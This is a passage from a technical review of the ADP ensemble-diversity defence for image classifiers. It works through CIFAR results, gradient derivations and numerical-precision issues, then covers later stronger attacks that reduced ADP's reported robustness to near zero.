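In practice, ADP's members made more mistakes. When Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, ADP raised the members' average test error from 8.5% to 9.5%. The entropy term alone raised it to 9.1%, so that term may account for more than half of the increase. On CIFAR-100, the average rose from 35.7% to 39.6%. The ensemble's error still fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 29.8% on CIFAR-100.

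These were small networks, and Abe and colleagues list ADP among the methods whose benefits appeared only in such networks. They did not test ADP or any other measure that leaves out the true class. Among their large-network ensembles, the two measures that act only on the true class did harm in 70% of cases, compared with 54% for the two that act on the whole vector. This is a weak hint in favour of leaving out the true class, as ADP does, because the ranges of weights were not matched and they found no significant difference between the two types.

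### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues use the term joint training for training an ensemble on the cross-entropy of its averaged prediction, which is the prediction used at test time. By the decomposition above, this is the same as training on the members' average loss with a reward for the cross-entropy gap, at a weight of 1. In their ImageNet experiments, joint training did worse than independent training for all eight network designs they tried. Five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for independently trained ones, and three DenseNets reached 60.8% compared with 70.6%.

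They attribute this to learner collusion, which is easiest to see in regression. If K members all predict the same number and an offset c_k is added to each, with the offsets summing to zero, the ensemble's prediction doesn't change, but the spread and the average member error both rise by the average of the c_k². These increases cancel in the joint training loss, so it doesn't change either. The members now look diverse, but their predictions differ only by the added offsets.

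Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in regression ensembles trained on four datasets. When the members were trained jointly, removing each one's constant offset typically eliminated about half the measured diversity. Dropping some members at random also sharply raised the ensemble's error, as expected if the members' offsets had been cancelling out. Ensembles trained with a low weight on diversity were barely affected. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained classifiers had a larger gap between training and test loss.

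A weight above 1 is worse still, because the loss then has no lower limit. Suppose every member but one gives the true class a probability of 1, and the last member's probability for it shrinks towards 0. That member's cross-entropy grows without limit, but the ensemble's never exceeds log(K/(K − 1)). The gap between them therefore grows without limit too, and with a weight above 1, the reward for that gap lowers the loss faster than the member's cross-entropy raises it.

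ADP avoids both the runaway loss and collusion over the true class. Its log-determinant is never above 0 and its entropy is at most log L, so the loss can't fall below −α · log L for any β. The loss also includes each member's full cross-entropy, and moving probability away from the true class does not by itself increase the determinant.

Members can still collude over the wrong classes. Suppose the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are divided into three sets, and a constant is added to each member's logits for a different set. If the constant is large enough to dominate the member's other preferences among the wrong classes, but too small to displace the true class, the determinant is close to 1 on every image. The members need not have learned anything different about the images. Pang and colleagues measured larger determinants on test images for ADP than for ordinary training, but a fixed preference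 would also carry over to test images. Removing each member's average preference among the wrong classes and recalculating the determinant would show how much of the diversity depends on the image. Jeffares and colleagues did something similar with offsets in regression.

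## Optimising the determinant when there are many classes

ADP's benefit shrank when Pang and colleagues moved from ten classes to a hundred. On CIFAR-100, a three-member ensemble had 11.7% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 after ordinary training, and 18.3% with ADP. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 23.4% and 48.4%. They attributed the difference to the wrong-class probabilities, which at the optimum are proportional to 1/(L − 1) and so could cause "a numerical obstacle" in training when the number of classes, L, is large. But this explanation can't be right as it stands, because the determinant uses normalised predictions, which removes the effect of their overall size.

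### Results on CIFAR-100

Pang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 ensembles with PGD and two close relatives, one without the random start and one that adds momentum to the steps. Robust accuracy was:

| Attack | ε | Ordinary training | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 26.6% | 32.1% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| No random start | 0.005 | 21.6% | 26.1% |
| No random start | 0.01 | 10.1% | 14.8% |
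| Momentum | 0.005 | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 11.2% | 17.1% |

CIFAR-100 is a harder task than CIFAR-10, which explains part of the contrast between them. These ensembles classify only about 70% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so there is less accuracy to protect. As a share of clean accuracy, ADP raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 from 17% to 26% on CIFAR-100 and from 25% to 52% on CIFAR-10. The gain is still smaller on CIFAR-100, but the gap between the datasets is narrower than in absolute accuracy.

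The attack was also weak. Its ten steps of size ε/10 could move a pixel value by at most ε in total, so a value that started near one edge of the budget could not reach the other. *TRS* reports a stronger test, with 50 steps of size ε/5 and five random starts, in which ADP kept 0.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. It kept 0.2% under each of the two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack. These were new ensembles, so differences in training may explain some of the drop from 18.3%. *TRS* doesn't include an ordinary ensemble in its table, but accuracy can't be negative, so ADP's gain over one under this PGD attack was at most 0.4 percentage points. An ensemble of this size can do better at this budget, since the method that *TRS* proposes kept 23.0%.

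Training may therefore have failed to make the members diverse on CIFAR-100, or it may have made them diverse without protecting them. The determinant that the members reached would help to show which happened, but Pang and colleagues published its distribution only for CIFAR-10. They also did not train a CIFAR-100 ensemble with the entropy term alone, so even the small gains in the table may not come from the determinant.

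There is even less evidence for larger numbers of classes. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, appears in their paper only as a worked example for choosing α. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, added a form of adversarial training to four existing ensemble defences and also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Tests of a determinant objective for robustness on 200 or 1,000 classes are hard to find, if there are any. *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes* (2025) applies the same theory to language models, which choose each word from a far larger set of options, but its aim is varied, good-quality responses rather than resistance to attack.

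### The gradient on a wrong-class logit

Pang and colleagues do not give the gradient of the log-determinant with respect to a member's logits, but it follows from their definition. Write z^k_j for member k's logit for class j. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, divides exp(z^k_j) by a sum over all classes. That sum is the same for all of a member's probabilities, so it cancels in the normalised vector:

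v^k_j = exp(z^k_j) / √( Σ_{i≠y} exp(2z^k_i) ).

Small probabilities therefore cause problems in the calculation only when they are extremely small. In 32-bit arithmetic, the squares in this formula round to zero only if every wrong-class logit is more than about 40 below the true-class logit.

The gradient takes four more steps:

1. Make v^1 to v^K the columns of a matrix V, so that G = VᵀV. Let W = VG⁻¹, with columns w^1 to w^K. A small change in the entry v^k_j changes log det G at a rate of 2w^k_j.
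2. Raising z^k_j changes v^k_j at a rate of v^k_j(1 − (v^k_j)²). It changes every other entry v^k_i at a rate of −v^k_i(v^k_j)², because the vector keeps its length of 1.
3. Multiplying these rates and adding them up gives 2v^k_j w^k_j − 2(v^k_j)²(v^k · w^k).
4. VᵀW = GG⁻¹ is the identity matrix, so v^k · w^k = 1.

The result is

∂ log det G / ∂z^k_j = 2v^k_j (w^k_j − v^k_j).

The vector w^k is the component of v^k orthogonal to every other member's vector, divided by that component's squared length. If θ is the angle between v^k and the span of the other members' vectors, the length of w^k − v^k is cot θ.

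In the earlier example, two members split their wrong-class probability (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The gradient on the first member's three logits is about (1.72, −1.57, −0.15). Training would raise its logit for the first class and lower its logit for the second, where the other member has a relatively larger share. If the second member's shares are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the gradient has the same signs but is about 24 times smaller, at (0.071, −0.065, −0.006). Each gradient's entries sum to zero because adding a constant to all the wrong-class logits leaves v^k unchanged.

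The absolute values of a member's logit gradients add up to at most 2 cot θ, whatever the number of classes, so with more classes the same maximum total is spread over more logits. If the probability is distributed fairly evenly, a typical entry is about 2 cot θ/(L − 1) for L classes. At θ = 60°, that is 0.13 for ten classes, 0.012 for a hundred and 0.0012 for a thousand.

The determinant's gradient on the wrong-class logits does shrink as 1/(L − 1), as Pang and colleagues suspected. But the cross-entropy gradient on a wrong-class logit is F^k_j, which shrinks at about the same rate, so the two remain comparable. With β = 0.5, the typical size of the determinant's gradient at 60° is 0.064 for ten classes and 0.0058 for a hundred. The average cross-entropy gradient on the same logits at ADP's theoretical optimum is 0.046 for ten classes and 0.0064 for a hundred. Pang and colleagues also used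 Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a uniform shrinkage would largely cancel out.

Real predictions are also far from even. Suppose that on a photograph of a maple, a member gives 0.2 to oak and spreads 0.1 evenly over the other 98 wrong classes of CIFAR-100. Oak then accounts for 99.7% of the squared length of v^k, and the other 98 classes barely affect the determinant. If all the members favour oak in this way, their vectors are almost parallel. To make them orthogonal, training must leave at most one member with oak as its main alternative and push the others towards classes that may look nothing like a tree. Ten-class problems also have similar pairs, such as cats and dogs, but a larger set of classes is likely to contain more of them. The conflict between orthogonality and what members learn from the images seems a more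 plausible obstacle than the size of the probabilities.

The gradient can explode as a member's vector approaches the span of the others, because θ goes to 0 and cot θ grows without limit. The bound on the total gradient is 1.2 at 60°, 11 at 10° and 115 at 1°. The gradient's direction depends on the small differences that remain between the members, so the gradient is largest when its direction is most arbitrary.

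The factor v^k_j makes the gradient vanish for a class that a member has dropped. If the class's logit is 7 below that of the member's leading wrong class, v^k_j is about a thousandth of the leading entry, and the gradient shrinks accordingly. The other terms of the loss help little, because their gradients on that logit are proportional to F^k_j, which is also small. An early division of the classes among members may therefore persist even if a better one exists. Three members can divide 99 wrong classes equally in about 10^45 ways, compared with 1,680 ways for nine classes. A dropped class can still recover, because the logits for different images depend on the same network weights, so training on one image can raise the class's logit on another.

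The determinant equals 1 only if the members' wrong-class predictions are orthogonal, which requires that no two members give probability to the same wrong class. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so training can approach 1 but not reach it. This matters little in practice. Suppose three members divide the wrong classes equally, and each gives the classes in its own third ten times as much probability as the other wrong classes. The cosine between any two members is then 0.21 and the determinant is 0.89. A hundredfold ratio raises the determinant to 0.999. These values are the same for any number of classes L that allows an equal split, but each member has to suppress 66 wrong classes when L is 100, compared with six when L is 10.

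### Members that start nearly parallel

At the start of training, a network's logits are usually close together, so its probabilities are nearly uniform. A simple model shows how similar this makes the members. Suppose each member's wrong-class logits are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the logits of two members for the same class have correlation ρ. With many classes, the averages of exp(z^1_j + z^2_j) and exp(2z^k_j) approach exp(σ²(1 + ρ)) and exp(2σ²). Dividing one by the other gives

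cosine ≈ exp(−σ²(1 − ρ)).

| Spread σ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Two members can therefore be almost parallel either because their logits barely vary or because their logits vary in the same way. At random initialisation, both ρ and σ are small. Training increases σ, but it also increases ρ as the members learn which classes resemble each other.

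The number of classes, L, does not appear in the formula, so starting with nearly parallel members is as much a problem for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet. L affects only how much the cosine varies from input to input. When σ is small, the gap between the cosine and 1 varies by about 50% with ten classes, 14% with a hundred and 4% with a thousand, so with ten classes the members start noticeably further apart on some inputs.

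Near-parallel vectors also give the determinant a large influence at the start of training. For two members with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the absolute gradients of the determinant term with respect to one member's logits sum to about 5.6 at β = 0.5, while the corresponding sum for cross-entropy never exceeds 2. The first division of the classes may therefore depend more on the random initial weights than on the images.

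An experiment by Mehrtens and colleagues gives some evidence on whether such an early division lasts. They applied Sample Diversity, alone or together with ADP, for only the first three passes through CIFAR-10, then trained the ensemble normally. In ensembles with shared early layers, accuracy on corrupted images was 51.6% and 51.2% respectively, compared with 52.3% with no diversity term. Keeping Sample Diversity on throughout gave 54.5%. The short phase had no lasting benefit, which suggests that ordinary training can undo an early split. However, they measured accuracy, not the split itself, and three passes may be too few for members to drop classes completely.

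### Ensemble size and numerical precision

Adding members makes the determinant much smaller. If every pair of members has the same cosine c, the Gram matrix has K − 1 eigenvalues of 1 − c and one of 1 + (K − 1)c, so

det G = (1 − c)^(K−1) · (1 + (K − 1)c).

For c = 0.9, this gives:

| Members | Determinant | Logarithm | Upper bound on a member's total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | −1.7 | 4.1 |
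| 3 | 0.028 | −3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.00046 | −7.7 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | −14.1 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −40.9 | 5.8 |

The determinant falls by 17 orders of magnitude as the ensemble grows from two members to 20, but the bound on the gradient rises by less than half. The gradient depends on the angle between one member and the span of the rest, and that angle changes little as K grows. A tiny determinant therefore does not by itself mean that training is unstable. But it makes the loss a poor measure of progress, because a term of −14 can hide changes of a few tenths in cross-entropy.

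A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits and can be as small as 10⁻³⁸, so it can represent every determinant in the table. The determinant becomes inaccurate only when 1 − c is close to the rounding error in the entries of G, which means a cosine above roughly 0.999999. In the Gaussian model, the cosine is that high only if the logits hardly differ. Half precision, which many training programs use to save memory, is riskier. It has about three significant digits and rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so the determinant for 20 members would become 0 and its logarithm minus infinity.

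Computing the log-determinant directly avoids that underflow. TensorFlow's *tf.linalg.logdet* does this for positive definite matrices, whose eigenvalues are all positive. The standard method factorises G into a triangular matrix and its transpose, then doubles the sum of the logarithms of the triangular matrix's diagonal entries. This method still fails if rounding turns a very small eigenvalue negative, so it is safest to calculate G in 32-bit arithmetic even when the rest of the network uses half precision.

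Programmers often add a small offset as a further safeguard, and its effect depends on where they add it. Adding 10⁻⁶ to each diagonal entry of G raises every eigenvalue by 10⁻⁶. This has almost no effect at c = 0.9 but limits the gradient when members coincide. Adding 10⁻⁶ to the determinant multiplies the gradient by det G/(det G + 10⁻⁶). At c = 0.9, that factor is 0.42 for eight members and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for 20, which leaves almost no gradient from the objective.

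Pang and colleagues timed a 20-member ensemble on ten classes, where the exact determinant is zero because the Gram matrix has at least 11 zero eigenvalues. A diagonal offset or rounding error would also explain how they could do this. With an offset of 10⁻⁶, these eigenvalues would contribute about −152 to the log-determinant, so the loss would be finite.

Mehrtens and colleagues replaced the determinant with the logarithm of the average χ² distance between pairs of members, which needs no matrix inverse and works for any number of members. (Their printed formula omits the square on the difference between two probabilities, and without it the sum would always be zero.) In shared-layer ensembles on CIFAR-10, this version of ADP reached 53.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 53.5% for the original. They judged it equally good and numerically more stable. The change removes the limit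 on ensemble size but does not address the conflict over similar classes, because the new term is also largest when no two members share a wrong class.

### Retuning the entropy weight

A simpler explanation for weak results on CIFAR-100 is that the entropy weight α was too high. Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, as on CIFAR-10, although their own equation for the optimal true-class probability F_y depends on L. The maximum entropy is log L, so the same α rewards uncertainty more when there are more classes. Solving their equation for three members gives:

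| Classes | F_y at α = 2 | Each wrong class in a member's own set | α that keeps F_y at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.137 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.7 |

With 100 classes, the loss is lowest when every member gives the true class a probability of only 0.37. In theory the prediction is still safe, because the remaining 0.63 is spread thinly and no wrong class gets more than 0.019 from any member. A real network is unlikely to spread it so thinly, and if it puts most of the 0.63 on two or three similar classes, one of them may overtake the true class. This may partly explain why ADP raised the average error of individual members by 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

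Halving α to about 1 would restore the balance that ADP had on CIFAR-10. To reach a true-class probability of 0.9 with three members, α would have to be 0.76 for ten classes, 0.49 for a hundred and 0.37 for a thousand. α should also rise in proportion to the number of members, K, because the equation contains only the ratio α/K. These values come from the single-input theory, so they are better used as starting points for a search than as final settings. Retuning α would show whether excessive smoothing held ADP back, but only if the experiment also recorded the determinant and used an attack as strong as the one in *TRS*.

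### Temperature, more members and class dropout

Pang and colleagues suggested three remedies for large L and left them for future work. Mehrtens and colleagues have since tested one of them, larger ensembles, but against image corruption rather than adversarial attacks.

#### A high training temperature

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. Pang and colleagues proposed using a high T in training, to enlarge the wrong-class probabilities, and T = 1 at test time. Enlarging these probabilities does not help the determinant, because normalisation already cancels their size. A high T also makes the members look more alike, because it divides the spread of the logits by T. The cosine in the Gaussian model becomes exp(−σ²(1 − ρ)/T²). With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it rises from 0.61 at T = 1 to 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.97 at T = 4.

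When the vectors are nearly parallel, raising the temperature T leaves the determinant's gradient about the same size. Multiplying T by ten makes the angle θ ten times smaller and cot θ ten times larger, but each logit then has a tenth of its former effect on the probabilities, so the two changes cancel. The cross-entropy gradient has no growing factor to offset the logits' weaker effect, so it falls by a factor of about ten. Early in training, a high temperature therefore acts much like a larger β.

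Later, the network can adapt by learning larger logits. The optimal probabilities during training satisfy the same equation as before, so at L = 100 and α = 2 each member still assigns the true class a probability of 0.37. Switching to T = 1 at test time then sharpens the predictions, raising this probability to 0.92 if training used T = 2 and above 0.999 if it used T = 4. This would offset the excessive smoothing, but very confident predictions can also weaken PGD by making the loss gradient round to zero. Testing this remedy would need attacks that don't depend on the scale of the outputs.

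#### More members

At the optimum, a member gives each wrong class in its own set a probability of K(1 − F_y)/(L − 1). Adding members increases K, but if α is fixed, it also increases F_y. At L = 100 and α = 2, going from three members to nine raises F_y from 0.37 to 0.77, so the probability of each wrong class in a member's set rises only from 0.019 to 0.021. If α also triples, to 6, the probability rises from 0.019 to 0.057. With more members, each has fewer classes to keep, but there are more networks to train and run.

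Mehrtens and colleagues compared ensembles of five and 20 members on CIFAR-100, using members that share their early layers. They scaled each ensemble's confidence with a fitted temperature before measuring calibration error:

| Members | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No diversity term | 71.0% | 28.8% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
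| 5 | ADP | 70.8% | 29.2% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| 20 | No diversity term | 72.1% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 20 | ADP | 71.8% | 30.9% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

ADP's gain on corrupted images rose from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs, but its calibration error on clean images became much worse. With five fully separate members, accuracy on corrupted images similarly rose from 30.0% to 30.8%, and calibration error on clean images rose from 5.5% to 12.8%.

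Mehrtens and colleagues think all the diversity terms struggled on CIFAR-100 because it has many classes and their ensembles had few members. They saw some improvement with 20 members but concluded that datasets with many classes "remain a problem". They suggest comparing the members' internal activations instead, whose size does not depend on the number of classes.

#### Class dropout

The last proposal is to calculate the ensemble entropy on a random sample of classes at each training step. This would reduce the entropy reward, which might correct for an α that is too high, but lowering α is simpler. The determinant would still use every wrong class, so its gradient formula would not change.

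A different method would be to compute the determinant on a sample of the wrong classes at each step. If each step used m of the L − 1 wrong classes, a sampled logit would have a typical gradient proportional to 1/m instead of 1/(L − 1). But it would be sampled in only a fraction m/(L − 1) of the steps, so its average gradient would be about the same, with more noise. The sample would also need at least K classes, or the determinant would be zero. Sampling might help when predictions are spread unevenly. In the maple example, leaving oak out of some samples would let the other 98 classes affect the determinant, and members could learn to differ on those without giving up the most plausible alternative.

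## What the determinant objective did to transfer and robust accuracy

ADP appeared to double an ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019, but stronger attacks in 2020 reduced the same trained ensemble's robust accuracy to 0% at the same perturbation budget. Most of the original gain came from the entropy term rather than the determinant, and in later tests most adversarial examples still transferred between ADP's members.

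### The 2019 experiments

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy only, with the entropy term added (α = 2, β = 0), and with both the entropy and determinant terms added (α = 2, β = 0.5). They ran seven white-box attacks on each ensemble.

Four of the attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, have an ℓ∞ budget ε. FGSM takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, while the other three each took ten steps of size ε/10. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM is BIM with momentum. JSMA alters a few pixel values at a time, up to a fraction γ of the total. C&W and EAD have no fixed budget and search for a small perturbation that causes an error. A larger constant c puts more weight on causing the error and less on keeping the perturbation small. Both ran for 1,000 iterations.

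| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Entropy term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.15 | 6.3% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM, ε = 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
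| CIFAR-10 | MIM, ε = 0.01 | 23.8% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, γ = 0.05 | 29.5% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, c = 0.1 | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, c = 1 | 17.5% | 64.5% | 67.3% |

Under PGD at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the entropy term accounted for 19.8 of the 25 percentage points that ADP gained. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests with an ℓ∞ budget, it accounted for between 79% and 91% of the gain. The determinant contributed most of the gain only under JSMA and the strongest version of C&W.

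Still, adding the determinant helped in every CIFAR-10 test, by between 2.5 and 10.5 points. The largest improvement, under JSMA, is the least certain. All the JSMA results are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that Pang and colleagues used only 200 images. The standard error of each figure would then be about 3.5 points.

These results don't fully separate the effect of softer predictions from that of more diverse ones. The entropy term also made the determinant much larger than in the ordinary ensemble, even with β = 0, because it constrains only the members' average over the wrong classes and individual members can still differ. A better control would train each member separately with label smoothing, to the same true-class probability of 0.59. Label smoothing pushes every member towards the same uniform spread over the wrong classes, so it would soften the predictions without making them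 diverse.

Results from five-member ensembles suggest that softness matters. Pang and colleagues kept α at 2, which raises the optimal true-class probability from 0.59 with three members to 0.75 with five, so the predictions should be less soft. ADP's gain under PGD at ε = 0.01 was only 6.8 points with five members, from 37.4% to 44.2%. This evidence is weak because the ordinary ensemble's rise from 23.4% with three members to 37.4% with five was probably due mostly to the weak attack. Under a stronger PGD attack, Yang and colleagues measured 1.1% accuracy for three ordinary members and 1.8% for five.

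To measure transfer, Pang and colleagues used PGD and MIM at ε = 0.05 to make adversarial examples against each CIFAR-10 ensemble member, then tested them on the other two. They found that ADP significantly reduced both targeted and untargeted transfer. However, their untargeted tables record each member's accuracy on all the attacked images. If an attack fails on the member it was designed for, the others will probably classify the image correctly too, which will make the members look more diverse than they are.

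### The 2020 re-evaluation

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry expected standard attacks to work on ADP because they saw nothing in its loss that should cause gradient masking, but two of the published results looked odd to them.

The first oddity was that ADP seemed to beat adversarial training. The comparison, at ε = 0.02, was between ADP's 30.4% under PGD and an adversarially trained model's 27.8% under BIM, which are different attacks. When both models face the same attack, ADP still does better under three of the four: BIM (31.0% to 27.8%), MIM and FGSM. It does worse under PGD (30.4% to 32.8%).

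Although BIM and PGD differ only in where they start, BIM tended to be more effective on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, even against the ordinary ensemble. This was not the case on MNIST.

The step size can explain why a random start might weaken the attack, because ten steps of ε/10 can't move a pixel value across the whole allowed range. Suppose the best perturbation raises a value by ε, and the gradient points that way at every step. BIM starts from the original value and raises it by exactly ε. PGD starts from a random point in the range, and whenever that point is below the original value, it runs out of steps before reaching the full increase. Averaged over all random starts, PGD raises the value by only 0.75ε.

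Tramèr and his co-authors suspected that the attacks had simply not converged. They took the CIFAR-10 ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping ε at 0.01:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three attempts per image | 7% |
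| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size lets a value cross the whole range, and this alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy. The further fall to 10% shows that the attack also needs many steps, because the gradient's direction changes along the way. Running PGD for more than 250 iterations made no difference.

The evaluation used the Brendel & Bethge attack on the images that PGD could not break. This attack starts from a misclassified image well outside the perturbation budget, here one made with PGD at ε = 0.15. It then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the clean image, looking for the misclassified point closest to that image.

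They did not run this sequence on an ordinary ensemble, but it could not have scored lower than ADP's 0% at ε = 0.01, which is less than a third of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. ADP therefore had no advantage left in robust accuracy at that budget.

### Softer predictions as a possible cause of slow attacks

ADP's advantage shrank as attacks improved. It was 25 points under ten-step PGD. Yang and colleagues trained their own three-member ensembles and attacked them with 50 steps of size ε/5 and five random starts. At ε = 0.01, they measured 9.3% robust accuracy for ADP and 1.1% for ordinary training, a gap of about 8 points. This pattern would make sense if the entropy term mainly slows attacks down.

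Vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the reason. The rounding problem that Croce and Hein describe affects very confident models, but ADP makes predictions less confident. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so small gradients don't shrink its steps.

A more plausible explanation is that the entropy term keeps the average prediction close to a fixed target, which may make the loss nearly flat around each training image. There, small irregularities determine the sign of the gradient, and the sign may change from one step to the next. The attack would still succeed, but only after many more steps.

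Softer predictions might also provide some real protection. At ADP's theoretical optimum for three members on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.59 and each wrong class 0.046, a log-probability gap of about 2.5. If an ordinary ensemble gives the true class 0.99 and the leading wrong class 0.005, the gap is 5.3. An attacker has a smaller gap to close against ADP, so ADP is harder to fool only if its predictions also change much more slowly as the image changes.

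*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which Pang co-authored, found signs of both effects. It tested ADP on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The ensemble had three ResNet-110 members, according to the supplement to the conference version (Dong, 2020). The attacks included DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and NATTACK, a black-box attack that learns a distribution of perturbations around the image that are likely to fool the model. NATTACK was limited to 20,000 queries.

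| Attack | One ordinary network | ADP | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| NATTACK | 0.0% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy under BIM and under NATTACK differs by at most 0.3 points. NATTACK, which uses no gradients, leaves ADP with only a fifth of the accuracy that BIM does. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a warning sign of gradient masking.

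But NATTACK also needed a larger perturbation against ADP than against the ordinary network. The median ℓ∞ size was 0.005 for ADP, 0.002 for the ordinary network and 0.030 for the adversarially trained one. ADP may therefore have made attacks somewhat harder as well as slower. An ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-110 networks would have been a fairer comparison, since averaging the networks' predictions might alone account for some of the difference.

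Yang and colleagues found further signs that ADP may obscure its gradients. An eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under their white-box attack at ε = 0.02, but only 0.4% against adversarial examples generated on other ensembles.

Three-member ADP ensembles kept 20.9% accuracy at ε = 0.01 against adversarial examples made on ordinary ensembles, and 34.7% against examples made on separately trained ADP ensembles. For the two other diversity objectives tested, ensembles trained with the same objective were better substitutes for the attacker than ordinary ones, as one would expect. ADP ensembles may be poor substitutes because attacks on them converge badly. They may also divide the wrong classes differently in each training run.

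None of these re-evaluations included an ensemble trained with the entropy term alone, so the role of soft predictions remains a hypothesis. Running the 2020 sequence of attacks on such an ensemble, and on one trained with label smoothing, would test it.

### Transfer between members and black-box attacks

Yang and colleagues also measured transfer with their stronger PGD attack. They chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that all three members classified correctly and attacked each member at ε = 0.03. Between 60% and 70% of the attacks on one ADP member also fooled another. Pang and colleagues had seen less transfer even with a larger budget of 0.05. The likely reason is that their attacks were weaker, if they used the same ten steps as in their white-box tests.

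ADP did somewhat better than ordinary training against attackers who had no access to its parameters. Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions of each image on separate ordinary ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. At ε = 0.01, three-member ensembles had 20.9% accuracy with ADP and 9.6% without it. At 0.02 the figures were 0.6% and 0.1%, and at 0.03 both were zero. Using eight members instead of three left ADP's accuracy at ε = 0.01 almost unchanged, at 21.2%.

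In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, ADP did no better than a single ordinary network against adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network at ε = 8/255. Across four attack methods, ADP's accuracy was between 70.4% and 73.4%, always within 1.1 points of the ordinary network's.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, gave the attacker more to work with. Their attacker has some or all of the training images and can ask the defended model to label them, along with new synthetic images. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels, makes adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the defended model. Mahmood and colleagues trained ADP with three ResNet-56 members on CIFAR-10 and compared it with one undefended ResNet-56:

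| Attacker's access | Attack on the substitute | Undefended network | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images, no queries | PGD | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| All training images, no queries | MIM | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| All training images and queries | PGD | 37.4% | 22.6% |
| All training images and queries | MIM | 25.9% | 14.7% |

When the attacker could query the model, ADP was 11 to 15 points less accurate than the single network under these attacks. The gap was larger when the attacker had only three quarters of the training images, at 23 points under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the two models were about equally accurate under the same untargeted attacks.

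Mahmood and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as slightly worse and have no explanation for it. Averaging three networks may remove some of their individual quirks, which would make the labels easier for a substitute to learn. If so, an ordinary three-member ensemble should be just as vulnerable, but they did not test one.

### Clean accuracy, adversarial training and detection

ADP does not lower an ensemble's clean accuracy much, but the improvement Pang and colleagues reported is too small to rely on. With ADP, their ensemble made 22 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 4 fewer on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Yang and colleagues averaged three runs on CIFAR-10 and measured 92.8% accuracy for three ADP members and 93.9% for three ordinary ones. They used a different optimiser for each method, which could account for some of the loss. Mahmood and colleagues reported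 94.3% with ADP and 92.8% without it, but the ADP result came from three networks and the other from one.

Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training. In each batch, half the images were adversarial examples, made with ε drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.04 for FGSM and 0.02 for the other attacks, was:

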